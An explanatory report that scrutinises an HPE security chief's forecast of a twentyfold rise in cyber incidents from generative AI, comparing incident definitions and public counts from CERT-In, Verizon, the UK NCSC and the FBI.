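# The HPE security chief's forecast of a twentyfold rise in cyber incidents from generative AI

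## What Aman Raheja said, and what the report of it leaves open

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is an American company that sells servers, data storage and networking equipment to businesses and governments. In February 2026 the Indian news site Rediff published a forecast by Aman Raheja, the executive who runs HPE's own computer security. Raheja said that cybersecurity incidents had risen fivefold over the previous year and could rise more than twentyfold in the coming year because of advances in generative AI. A cybersecurity incident is, roughly, an event that compromises the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information. Generative AI is software that learns from very large collections of examples and produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. On the plainest reading of the forecast, an organisation with 100 incidents in 2024 would have had 500 in 2025 and could face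 more than 10,000 in 2026. Rediff published no data from Raheja to support either figure.

HPE (2025) reported revenue of $34.3 billion for its 2025 fiscal year. Raheja is its global chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's systems and data. According to HPE's annual report, as reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), the CISO runs the security programme, reports to the chief operating and legal officer, and briefs the board's audit committee using the security department's own metrics. Raheja joined HPE in January 2025, having earlier been CISO of the health insurer Humana. *Leading Security and Managing Risk with Humana's CISO Aman Raheja*, an episode of the Future of Threat Intelligence podcast from his time at Humana, covers managerial questions such as how much risk a company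 should accept and how to measure whether its defences are effective. The forecast therefore comes from a practitioner with an inside view of one large company, where he had worked for about as long as the fivefold rise is supposed to have taken.

### The article of 11 February 2026

Rediff published *Cybersecurity incidents could surge 20 pc this year* (2026) under Aashish Aryan's byline. The short article gives no place or date for Raheja's remarks. No transcript, recording or earlier printing of the interview appears to be public, so the forecast is known only through Aryan's text. Aryan paraphrases both the fivefold and the twentyfold rise, and no direct quotation in the body of the article contains a figure.

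Raheja's direct quotations are about other topics. He said the pace of change in cybersecurity is now "more prominent than the change itself". He also said ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment, "is gaining new dimensions", but he gave no example of one. He expected threats from state actors (governments and groups working for them) to continue as geopolitical conditions shift. He said the industries with the most incidents change in a cycle that always returns to banking, finance, healthcare and defence.

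Raheja made two points about generative AI, both again reported in paraphrase. The first was that attackers can now send phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up a password or running harmful software, to millions of people in much less time than before. The second was that attackers instruct large language models, the kind of generative AI that works with text, to write new and more sophisticated programs for exploiting vulnerabilities in organisations' networks. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker in, and exploiting one means using it. HPE's *Security and reliability* defines the term more narrowly for the company's own purposes, as a weakness in a product that lets an attacker compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

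Raheja spoke of access, scale and speed, not cost. Commentators on the forecast tend to turn this into a claim that AI makes attacks cheaper, which is a reasonable inference, since an attacker who reaches more people in less time spends less on each of them. The only thing the article describes as low in cost is a defence, teaching users to recognise attacks, which he thought was becoming less effective as attacks became more sophisticated.

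Raheja spoke at greater length in *How can AI be used to commit fraud?* (2025), an episode of HPE's podcast *Technology Now* released six months earlier, on 7 August 2025. Asked whether attackers were using AI, he answered, "More than I would like to admit." He talked about phishing campaigns without the old flaws and about deepfakes, synthetic recordings that imitate a real person's voice or face. He said earlier deepfakes could put one false executive on a video call, while newer ones could put three on the same call, all pressing an employee to make a payment. He also described a scheme in which people working for a foreign state took remote jobs at technology companies, never appeared on camera and passed on part of their pay. Some had become system administrators. Raheja worried that such a person might stop being content with a salary and install ransomware, which may be the sort of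 new dimension he had in mind in February.

The podcast has no growth figures, so it cannot confirm the forecast. In August Raheja talked mostly about quality, saying that false messages and false faces had become harder to recognise, while the February article is more about quantity. Better deception raises the share of attempts that succeed and greater volume raises the number of attempts, so a twentyfold forecast depends on how much of each the forecaster assumes. Raheja also said in August that companies that rush to adopt AI without proper security controls give attackers new systems to attack. The February article omits this route, by which incidents could rise even if the attackers' own tools did not improve.

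### Three values for "20-fold"

The article gives three versions of the predicted increase in incidents: "over 20-fold" in its opening sentence, "20-fold" in a box of key points, and "20 pc" (Indian newspaper shorthand for per cent) in the headline. It also does not make entirely clear what starting point the increase is measured from.

The table sets the 2024 incident count to 1 and treats "the last year" as 2025, so the fivefold rise brings the count to 5. An N-fold rise here means that the later count is N times the earlier one. The last column assumes steady growth through the year.

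| Meaning given to "20" | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Rise on 2025 | Time for incidents to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty times the 2025 count | 1 | 5 | 100 | twentyfold | 2.8 months |
| Twenty times the 2024 count | 1 | 5 | 20 | fourfold | 6 months |
| 20 per cent above the 2025 count | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.2-fold | 3.8 years |

The more natural reading is 100, because an increase that "could increase over 20-fold in the coming year" would start from the current level, and "over" makes 100 a minimum. On this reading, the forecast is that growth will accelerate. A fivefold rise in a year means that incidents double about every five months, and they would now have to double in less than three.

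The value of 20 requires both figures to be measured against 2024, so that incidents go from 1 to 5 to 20. This is not the natural reading of the sentence, but the arithmetic gives a reason to take it seriously. If incidents rose fivefold again in 2026, they would reach 25 times the 2024 count, which is "over 20-fold", and a paraphrase could easily have lost the base year. Nothing in Aryan's text shows that Raheja reasoned this way. If he did, he was forecasting another year of the same growth, which is much less startling than a twentyfold rise in one year.

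The headline is almost certainly a mistake. A rise of a fifth after a fivefold rise would be a sharp slowdown, which would not fit well with everything else Raheja said about the pace of change. Yet the headline is in quotation marks, as if in his own words, and no other figure appears as direct speech. The key points support the article's "20-fold" less than they seem to, since whoever wrote them was most likely condensing the article. The "20-fold" figure therefore rests, in practice, on one sentence by the reporter, and the largest value a reader could take from the page is nearly seventeen times the smallest.

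### Whose incidents, and how likely

Aryan also did not say whether "the number of cybersecurity incidents" referred to incidents at HPE, among its customers, in India or worldwide. The report includes no definition of an incident and no named dataset. It is unclear whether generative AI is supposed to explain the past rise. The phrase "due to advancements in generative artificial intelligence" comes at the end of a sentence containing both figures, and may apply only to the forecast. If something else caused most of the fivefold rise, that rise is poor evidence of what AI will do next.

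HPE's own records are one possible source. Raheja had access to internal metrics, and his first year in the post matches the period. But those records count very different things. HPE's monitoring software logs 3.5 billion events a day, according to its security page, and an event is any recorded activity, most of it harmless. That count can multiply because a company has connected more equipment or changed its settings, and HPE absorbed Juniper Networks, a large maker of network equipment, during 2025. Far fewer incidents are serious enough to affect the business. In the annual report filed in December 2025, eight weeks before the article, HPE stated that no cybersecurity threat or past incident had materially affected it. That statement is compatible with a fivefold rise in minor incidents but harder to reconcile with a fivefold rise in serious ones, though a company of HPE's size could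 have had such a rise without a material effect.

Soon afterwards, in March 2026, HPE released *In the Wild*, a report on hostile activity its researchers observed during 2025. Lagonsin (2026) noted in *HPE report warns cyberattacks now run like big business* that it covers 1,186 active campaigns. A campaign is a series of related attacks, which may produce many incidents or none. This was HPE's first such report, so there is no earlier edition from which to calculate a yearly rise.

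The word "could" is compatible with a 5 per cent chance of a twentyfold rise and with a 60 per cent chance, which would call for very different preparations. It also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because if incidents only doubled in 2026, Raheja could still maintain that a twentyfold rise had been possible. Security chiefs have good reason to talk about bad cases, since planning for them is part of the job, but the article does not distinguish between a bad case and an expected one.

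HPE sells security products. In the quarter that ended on 31 January 2026, its security revenue was $255 million, up from $119 million a year earlier and a little under 3 per cent of its total revenue of $9,301 million (HPE, 2026). Much of the increase probably came from Juniper, whose business HPE now reports within the same networking division. Six weeks after the article, HPE announced new firewalls and controls on employees' use of AI, and advertised products for "escalating threat conditions". This commercial interest is a reason to ask for the data behind the twentyfold figure, but it is weak evidence that the figure is wrong, particularly as Raheja's own job is to defend the company's systems.

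### The forecast as an argument

Raheja did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks suggest one, and it can be judged in parts even though the dataset is missing. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Incidents rose fivefold over the past year.
2. Generative AI makes attacks easier to carry out and to scale up, and therefore cheaper.
3. More attacks yield more incidents.
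4. Defences do not keep pace.
5. So incidents could rise more than twentyfold in the coming year.

Only the claim about the past year includes a number, and the same increase again would be another fivefold rise. The claims about attacks and defences indicate the direction of change but not its size. Calculating a twentyfold rise from them would require knowing how many more attacks AI makes possible and what share of them succeed, and Raheja is not reported to have estimated either.

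The best-supported of Raheja's claims is that AI helps attackers, and a colleague later made a similar one. Green (2026), HPE's chief technology officer for networking, wrote in *Using AI to build a more resilient network* that AI had made the speed and scale of discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities "exponentially greater". He was referring to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is very good at software engineering and therefore at finding flaws in software. He added that defenders can use the same ability, which makes it harder to infer from better tools that incidents will rise.

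Attackers can use AI for phishing at scale or for writing code by asking a model for a message or a program and doing the rest by hand. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a series of steps on its own. Raheja is not reported as mentioning agents, but they matter to his argument because they could loosen a limit on the number of attacks. If attackers must supervise every step, they can launch only as many attacks as their working hours allow, however quickly a model writes.

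Raheja assumed, without saying so, that more attacks would lead to more incidents. Incidents rise in proportion to attacks only if the share of attempts that succeed stays about the same. That share may fall as attacks multiply, for example because mail filters already block a phishing message by the time its millionth copy is sent.

His view of defences was more mixed than the forecast suggests. He thought that user awareness was weakening and that companies would have to be "more aggressive and accurate", and he said that hiring more people would not be enough. Yet he also said that organisations such as HPE had adapted, and that things would "continue to get better" once companies learned to fit their detection systems to their own environments. In the August podcast he was more hopeful still, saying that attacks had always evolved and that technology had "always come up with an answer".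 Together, these remarks suggest a lag in which attackers are ahead for a time and defenders then catch up. For incidents to rise twentyfold within twelve months, that lag would have to do great harm in a single year.

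## What counts as a cyber incident

Raheja's forecast is about "the number of cybersecurity incidents", which depends heavily on what each organisation counts as an incident. One organisation records an incident when a thief copies its customer database, while another records one when an unknown computer checks whether a server is switched on. Such checks can multiply quickly without harming anyone, so a twentyfold rise in incidents could mean a catastrophe or just more harmless checks in the logs.

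### Events, attempts, incidents, breaches and losses

The broadest term is "event", which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define as "any observable occurrence that involves computing assets" in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, their guidance for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body. Their examples include a user trying to log in and the installation of a software update.

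The 3.5 billion events HPE records each day come to about 40,000 a second, or 1.3 trillion a year. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers just over 31,000 incidents, drawn from a little over a year of cases supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. HPE logs more events than that every second. If only one HPE event in ten billion led to an incident, the company would still have nearly 130 incidents a year.

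An attempt is a hostile action against a system, whether or not it succeeds. Phishing messages, password guesses and scans are all attempts. In a scan, a program checks which computers and services respond at a range of addresses and often whether they have known flaws. The attempts that a security system notices are a small subset of its events but still far outnumber incidents. Telangana Today's *India records over 265 million cyberattack attempts, report highlights rising cyber threats* (2026) reports more than 265 million attempts, whereas the Indian government counted about 2.4 million incidents in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). Dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of attempts that become incidents, because the counts come from different sources and may cover different periods.

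Verizon defines an incident as a "security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset". The harm must actually have happened, for example because a stranger has read the data, altered it, or stopped its owner from using it. NIST's current definition is wider. Nelson and colleagues, who take their wording from a 2014 US law, define an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" one of those three properties of information or an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or an organisation's security rules. If a security team stops an intruder just before they reach the data, that is an incident under NIST's definition but arguably not under Verizon's. NIST's glossary entry for *cybersecurity incident* still gives an older, narrower definition, which requires an impact on the organisation that calls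 for response and recovery.

The clause about security rules covers even employees who mean no harm. Verizon found that the use of unauthorised AI services had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on attempted leaks, and that its share had quadrupled in a year. An employee who pastes source code into a forbidden chatbot may have caused an incident under NIST's definition. A company that counts such cases could report a steep rise in incidents "due to" generative AI even if it faced no more attacks than before.

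Some incidents begin with a mistake rather than an attempted attack. One of Verizon's examples is an employee who leaves sensitive documents in the seat pocket of an aircraft or train. Attackers' use of AI would not directly affect incidents of this sort.

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if there is "confirmed disclosure" of data to an unauthorised party, not just possible exposure. More than 22,000 of its 31,000 incidents were breaches, but that share is probably too high for incidents in general, because forensic firms and insurers tend to see the serious cases. The share also varies greatly by industry. In healthcare, 1,438 of 1,492 incidents were breaches, compared with 1,300 of 3,809 in finance. Verizon warns that reporting rules can affect such differences.

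An incident can be serious without being a breach. A denial-of-service attack, for example, floods a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it, but usually takes no data. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) put the 2020 denial-of-service attack on the country's stock exchange in the same severity category as the 2021 ransomware attack on the Waikato health board.

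An incident can cause loss, in money or other harm, but the size of the losses can change quite differently from the number of incidents. NCSC NZ's *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025* lists 1,249 incidents, 377 of them with a direct financial loss, and total losses of $12.4 million, more than double those of the previous quarter. Its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* lists 1,131 incidents, down 9 per cent, 321 of them with a direct financial loss, and total losses of $3.2 million, down about 75 per cent.

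### What companies must report in India

An Indian outlet published Raheja's forecast, so Indian readers might compare it with the totals of the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that collects incident reports. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) give the legal definition of an incident as a "real or suspected adverse event" that violates a security policy and results in unauthorised access, disruption, unauthorised use of a computer or unauthorised changes to data. Apart from the word "suspected", this is fairly close to Verizon's definition.

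CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) list 20 types of incident that companies must report within six hours of noticing them. The list includes data breaches and ransomware, but also phishing attacks, "targeted scanning/probing of critical networks/systems" and suspicious activity affecting cloud services. It does not require any of these to succeed. CERT-In includes scanning because, it argues, anyone who gathers information about a critical system has already affected its confidentiality. By that reasoning, an attacker causes an incident just by learning which programs a server runs.

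The FAQs soften the rule somewhat by applying the six-hour deadline to severe incidents, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or very frequent incidents, and incidents that affect human safety. They also exempt companies from reporting a vulnerability unconnected with any incident. But CERT-In states that the FAQs are not a legal document, so a cautious company may well report more than they ask for.

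The law firm Linklaters noted in *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* that the earlier list had only 11 types of incident. A longer list can raise the official count even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. But the change to the list dates from 2022, so it is unlikely to explain much of a rise during 2025.

### How the NCSC grades severity

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accounts for differences between incidents by grading them. The scale below, from its *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), has been in use since 2018. Only the NCSC and law enforcement agencies may assign a grade.

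| Category | What qualifies | Who usually leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | NCSC |
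| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
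| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

The grade depends on the size of the victim as well as the damage. The same ransomware could cause a category 5 incident at a village shop and a category 2 incident at a company that supplies the nation's hospitals. The two lowest categories also include "preliminary indications" of an attack, so even this scale counts some cases where nothing has yet been compromised.

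Growth can differ widely between grades of incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* reports that the NCSC received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025, 429 of which were incidents that needed its support. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* gives totals of 430 for the year before and 371 for the year before that, so the total had stopped growing. But incidents in the top three categories, which the NCSC calls nationally significant, rose from 89 to 204, and those in category 2 rose from 12 to 18. There were none in category 1. A speaker could truthfully say that British incidents had not risen, had risen by half or had more than doubled.

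### The figures given to India's parliament

In August 2026 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked about breaches of critical information infrastructure. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, replied with CERT-In's figures for banking and healthcare. The table uses those figures as reported in Outlook Money's *Banking and Healthcare Sectors Saw Over 9.7 Lakh Cyber Incidents*. The full-year 2026 figures are rough estimates made by doubling those for January to June, and the last column divides each estimate by the 2025 count.

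| Count | 2025 | January–June 2026 | Half-year doubled | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, all "incidents" | 570,108 | 348,607 | 697,214 | 1.22 times |
| Banking, scans and probes | 470,445 | 309,288 | 618,576 | 1.31 times |
| Banking, vulnerable services | 99,663 | 39,319 | 78,638 | 0.79 times |
| Banking, targeted intrusion campaigns (counted separately) | 39 | 17 | 34 | 0.87 times |
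| Healthcare, all "incidents" | 34,480 | 18,855 | 37,710 | 1.09 times |
| Healthcare, scans and probes | 32,297 | 18,259 | 36,518 | 1.13 times |

In both periods the scans and vulnerable services add up exactly to the banking total, so it includes no stolen databases or ransomware attacks. About 83 per cent of the 2025 total were scans and probes, which are attempts. The other 17 per cent were vulnerable services, such as wrongly configured systems and outdated software, which an attacker might use but may never have attacked. In *India's Cyber Threat Expands Beyond Banks, Healthcare As Critical Sectors Digitise*, the Indian security company Quick Heal called the figures "detections", which is a better word for them than "incidents".

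Of the categories in the reply, targeted intrusion campaigns come closest to incidents in Verizon's sense, though a campaign is not a single incident. In 2025 there was one campaign for every 14,600 "incidents" in the banking total. On the doubled figures, campaigns fell by 13 per cent while the official total rose by 22 per cent.

Doubling a half-year count assumes that July to December will resemble January to June. If the count is growing steadily, doubling gives too low a figure for the year. If banking "incidents" grew by the same percentage each half-year throughout 2025 and 2026, the published figures imply growth of about 14.5 per cent per half-year, and the 2026 total would be 1.31 times the 2025 total instead of the 1.22 times that doubling gives. Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 would be better than either estimate, but the published figures include only a full-year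 total for 2025.

The campaign counts are also very small. At the 2025 rate, one would expect 19 or 20 campaigns in half a year, and chance alone could easily move that number by four or five, so 17 is no real evidence of a fall. CERT-In may still discover more intrusions from early 2026. The reply covers what the agency itself detected, so the counts also depend partly on where it looks.

These corrections are all small compared with a twentyfold rise. For banking "incidents" to reach twenty times the 2025 total, CERT-In would have to detect about 11 million in the second half of 2026, 32 times as many as in the first. For campaigns to grow as much, their number would have to rise from 17 in the first half to 763 in the second.

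### Cases that depend on the counting rule

A phishing email that a mail filter blocks is an event and an attempt. Verizon's definition excludes it because the message compromised nothing. Under NIST's definition, it is debatable whether a blocked message "imminently" endangered anything, while CERT-In's list includes phishing attacks. The number of attempts can far exceed the number of incidents in the mass phishing that Raheja described. Suppose an attacker sends a million messages, the filters stop nearly all of them, and two employees of one company give away their passwords. That is a million attempts and two compromised accounts, but the company would probably record one incident.

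If an attacker breaks into one supplier and takes the data of its 500 customers, that could count as one incident or 501. NIST's guidance uses the singular "incident" for an example in which a vendor's software is compromised and then distributed to customers. In India, CERT-In requires any organisation that notices an incident to report it and does not let one company transfer that duty to another, so a break-in at one supplier could produce hundreds of reports. Verizon found that 48 per cent of breaches involved a third party, a share that had risen by 60 per cent in a year. Switching from counting attacks on suppliers to counting the organisations affected could produce a very large rise in recorded incidents from the same set of attacks.

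An automated scan repeated a million times is perhaps the clearest example of high volume without harm. It may leave a million events in a log, which an analyst could count as a million attempts or as one. Verizon does not count it as an incident unless it disrupts the system. CERT-In's directions require targeted scans of critical networks to be reported, but do not specify whether repeated scans from the same source count once or every time. Running a scanning program hourly instead of daily raises the number of scans 24-fold, which is more than the twentyfold rise Raheja forecast for incidents.

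### Which of these counts could rise twentyfold in a year

The number of events could easily rise twentyfold through a change of settings alone. The number of attempts could too, at least for scans and phishing messages, because programs generate them and another million takes little extra effort. Any official total that consists mostly of scans could therefore rise twentyfold, although the Indian banking total shows no sign of such a rise so far.

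The number of known vulnerabilities is also rising fast. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. A count that includes unrepaired weaknesses, as CERT-In's does, could rise sharply for this reason alone. As of early November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

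A single attack could make losses rise twentyfold in a small country or a short period. New Zealand's losses would have had to go from $3.2 million to $64 million in a quarter, and one successful attack on a large company could cost that much. Such a jump would be weak evidence about the number of incidents. A single theft has much less effect on worldwide losses over a year.

A twentyfold rise in breaches, or in incidents as Verizon defines them, would be unprecedented in any of the series described here. Among the counts of serious incidents, the steepest yearly rise is the NCSC's, from 89 to 204 in 2025, or 2.3-fold. A twentyfold rise from 204 would bring the count to 4,080 nationally significant incidents a year, or about eleven a day. That is more than twice the number of tips of every kind that the NCSC received in 2025. The agency could hardly give each incident the support it gives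 now, so its count of incidents handled might stop rising before the attacks did. Richard Horne, its chief executive, warned in November 2026 of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin reported. Horne's claim is much weaker than Raheja's, since even a threefold rise in nationally significant incidents would be unprecedented.

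## Whether incidents rose fivefold in the year before February 2026

None of the main public counts of cyber incidents rose fivefold between 2024 and 2025. The UK's count of nationally significant incidents rose the most, by a factor of 2.3, and most of the others rose by less than 50%. Raheja's first premise is therefore very probably false as a claim about incidents in general. A few narrower measures grew much faster, and he may have had one of them in mind.

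### The counts for 2024 and 2025

India's figures come from a minister's reply to parliament in March 2026, which ThePrint covered in *Delhi tops cybersecurity incidents as cases double nationwide since 2021* (2026). Verizon's earlier totals are in its *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025), the short version of its previous breach report.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists 859,532 complaints for 2024. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) lists 3,204 complaints about data breaches for 2024.

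| Count | Latest period | What it includes | Year before | Latest year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, CERT-In | January–December 2025 | Incidents of all kinds, including scans | 2,041,360 | 2,944,248 | 1.44 times |
| Verizon, incidents | November 2024–October 2025 | Cases from contributors and public disclosures, 145 countries | 22,052 | 31,861 | 1.44 times |
| Verizon, breaches | November 2024–October 2025 | Incidents with confirmed disclosure of data | 12,195 | 22,625 | 1.86 times |
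| UK, NCSC, all incidents | September 2024–August 2025 | Incidents that needed the agency's support | 430 | 429 | 1.00 times |
| UK, NCSC, nationally significant | September 2024–August 2025 | The top three severity categories | 89 | 204 | 2.29 times |
| US, FBI, all complaints | January–December 2025 | Fraud, phishing, extortion and other online crime | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | 1.17 times |
| US, FBI, data breaches | January–December 2025 | Complaints about stolen or leaked data | 3,204 | 3,963 | 1.24 times |

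A fivefold rise would have taken CERT-In's count to 10.2 million and the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents to 445, more than the total number of incidents the agency supported that year.

None of these periods includes January 2026, and Raheja's "last year" may have run up to the day he spoke. But a surge in January could hardly account for the difference. CERT-In would have had to record about 7.5 million incidents that month, roughly 30 times its monthly average for 2025, for its count to have risen fivefold over the twelve months to the end of January 2026.

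In New Zealand, NCSC NZ recorded fewer incidents in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. Routine cases fell 8 per cent to 1,041, and incidents that could have caused national harm fell from 110 to 90. A fivefold rise over a year, at a steady pace, would require an increase of about 50 per cent each quarter. The fall is weak evidence against such a rise, because it covers only one quarter in one small country.

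### India's total and the second figure for 2024

CERT-In's count does support a weaker version of Raheja's premise, that growth was speeding up. *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a written answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, gives the totals from 2020 to 2024. The count fell by 1 per cent in 2022, then rose by 14 per cent in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2024. The 2025 total was 44 per cent higher than the 2024 total, but still only about two and a half times the 2020 total.

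Some of that growth may come from wider monitoring. The Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), a government paper published less than three weeks before the Rediff article, describes a malware-cleaning centre that covers 98 per cent of India's "digital population" and works with 1,427 organisations. The centre looks for infected devices, so it will find more of them as it reaches more networks. The paper has no matching figures for 2024, so we cannot use it to separate wider monitoring from more attacks. India also had more than a billion internet connections by 2025, and more connected devices give attackers more to scan.

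Indian police registered 65,893 cybercrime cases in 2022, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, about one for every 21 incidents in CERT-In's total. Police cases rose by 24 per cent that year, while CERT-In's count fell slightly. The police series ends in 2022, so it cannot be used to test the claim about 2025, but the differences between the two counts are a reason not to treat any one official total as the number of attacks in the country.

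Another government paper, the Press Information Bureau's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025), gives 2.268 million "cybersecurity incidents" for 2024 instead of 2.041 million. It also gives 1.029 million for 2022, when CERT-In counted 1.391 million. A simple revision would be unlikely to lower one year's figure and raise the other's, so the paper probably uses a different series. The paper is about fraud, and its footnote cites a release that it lists under the Ministry of Communications rather than CERT-In's parent ministry. The figures may come from public complaints to the national cybercrime portal, which the paper also discusses, but the Bureau does not identify the series.

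The same confusion may explain why Hindustan Times reported 2.438 million incidents for 2025, half a million fewer than CERT-In's total. The choice of figures makes little difference here, because dividing any of the 2025 figures by any of the 2024 figures gives a rise of between 1.07-fold and 1.44-fold.

### Verizon's changing sample

Verizon's two editions look comparable because they cover consecutive twelve-month periods. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to Verizon's website, although its introduction gives the less exact range of October 2024 to November 2025. The previous edition covered the twelve months before 1 November 2024, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

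The yearly totals are hard to compare because different organisations supplied the cases. Verizon wrote that contributors "sometimes come and go", that it had more of them this time, and that it had put more effort into collecting data in bulk on ransomware groups and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Suppose 80 contributors supply 275 incidents each, for a total of 22,000. If 35 similar contributors join the next year, the total rises to 31,625, very close to the figure in the 2026 edition, even though the original 80 saw no more incidents than before.

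The breakdown of the totals suggests something like this happened. The 2025 edition had 9,857 incidents that were not breaches, and the 2026 edition had 9,236. Breaches therefore account for the whole increase, and their share of all incidents rose from 55 to 71 per cent. Bulk data on extortion and ransomware would have this effect, because those attackers usually steal data before they demand money. A real shift towards data theft would too, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

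Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points for incidents and 0.9 for breaches, but those margins allow only for chance variation within a sample, not for a change in who supplies the data. It also warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Ransomware was involved in 44 per cent of breaches in one edition (roughly 5,400 cases) and 48 per cent in the next (roughly 10,900). An unknown part of that doubling is due to better collection.

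### Britain and the United States

The NCSC's figures are harder to dismiss because one agency grades all the incidents on the same scale. Its total stayed flat, as CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* also noted, while the share graded nationally significant rose from 21 to 48 per cent. Attacks may have become more damaging, or the agency, with limited staff, may have given more of its support to serious cases and less to minor ones. Limited staff could also have kept the total flat, so it is only weak evidence against Raheja.

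The counts of more serious incidents are very small. Advania's *NCSC Annual Review 2025*, a post on an IT company's forum, gives the number of "highly significant" incidents over four years as 1, 4, 12 and 18. The fourfold rise between the first two years consists of three extra incidents. Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, treated the latest increase of 50 per cent as a sign that British strategy may be moving too slowly. He may be right about the strategy, but even if the underlying rate had not changed, two such years would differ by six or more about one time in three by chance, whereas chance cannot explain the rise from 89 to 204.

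Only 10,153 of the complaints in the FBI's total, or 1 per cent, concern ransomware, data breaches, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or SIM swaps (the theft of someone's phone number). Fraud accounts for 45 per cent. The fastest growth that Security Point Break (2026) cites from the report was in government impersonation, where a criminal poses as an official. Those complaints rose 1.87-fold, from 17,367 to 32,424. Investment fraud rose 1.52-fold.

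Data breaches are the part of the FBI's report closest to Raheja's subject. Complaints about them rose by 24 per cent in 2025, but CU Times reported that they had fallen from 3,727 in 2023 to 3,204 in 2024. The 2025 figure is only 6 per cent higher than the 2023 figure.

The FBI also marked 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as involving AI. Total complaints rose by about 149,000, so even if all the AI cases were new, they would account for less than a sixth of the rise. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, so the true number of AI cases may be much higher.

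### HPE's own study of 2025

HPE Threat Labs' *2026 In the Wild Threat Report* (2026) covers the year in question but has no figures for 2024, so it cannot confirm or refute a fivefold rise. Besides the 1,186 campaigns, it reports 147,087 malicious domains, 57,956 malware files and 549 exploited vulnerabilities.

In the study, HPE Threat Labs wrote that attacks on critical infrastructure had risen every year since 2015 and "exponentially so since 2022", but gave no numbers. Steady growth of 10 per cent a year is exponential, so the word could describe a fivefold rise or a very modest one. HPE said in the press release that its researchers had seen an increase in the volume of attacks in 2025, again without giving a figure. If HPE's data had shown a fivefold increase, the company would have had good reason to put it in the headline.

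Most of the statistics come from customers of a Juniper security service and from honeypots, decoy systems put online to attract attackers. After buying Juniper, HPE said the combined research group had more data than before. Comparing HPE's own records for 2024 with the combined records for 2025 would therefore exaggerate the rise in attacks.

The honeypots received 44.5 million connection attempts in 2025. Only 36,600 requests matched a known attack pattern, about one for every 1,200 attempts. The five vulnerabilities that attackers tried most often date from 2014 to 2023, and four of them affect home routers or similar cheap devices. Old automated programs can produce this kind of traffic without a language model, so a rise in it would be weak evidence of generative AI's effect.

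### How wrong the counts could be

All these counts miss many incidents. CyberScoop (2026) noted that the FBI's figures depend entirely on the complaints people submit, and that an unknown number of victims never report. According to Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, a case enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, the record is detailed enough, and a contributor has that record.

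But a count can miss most incidents and still measure growth correctly. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those reported × average number of times each is counted

If the last three terms stay the same from one year to the next, dividing the later count by the earlier one cancels them out. An agency that hears of one incident in fifty in both years will still find the right growth factor, so under-reporting hides a rise only if the share of incidents reported falls.

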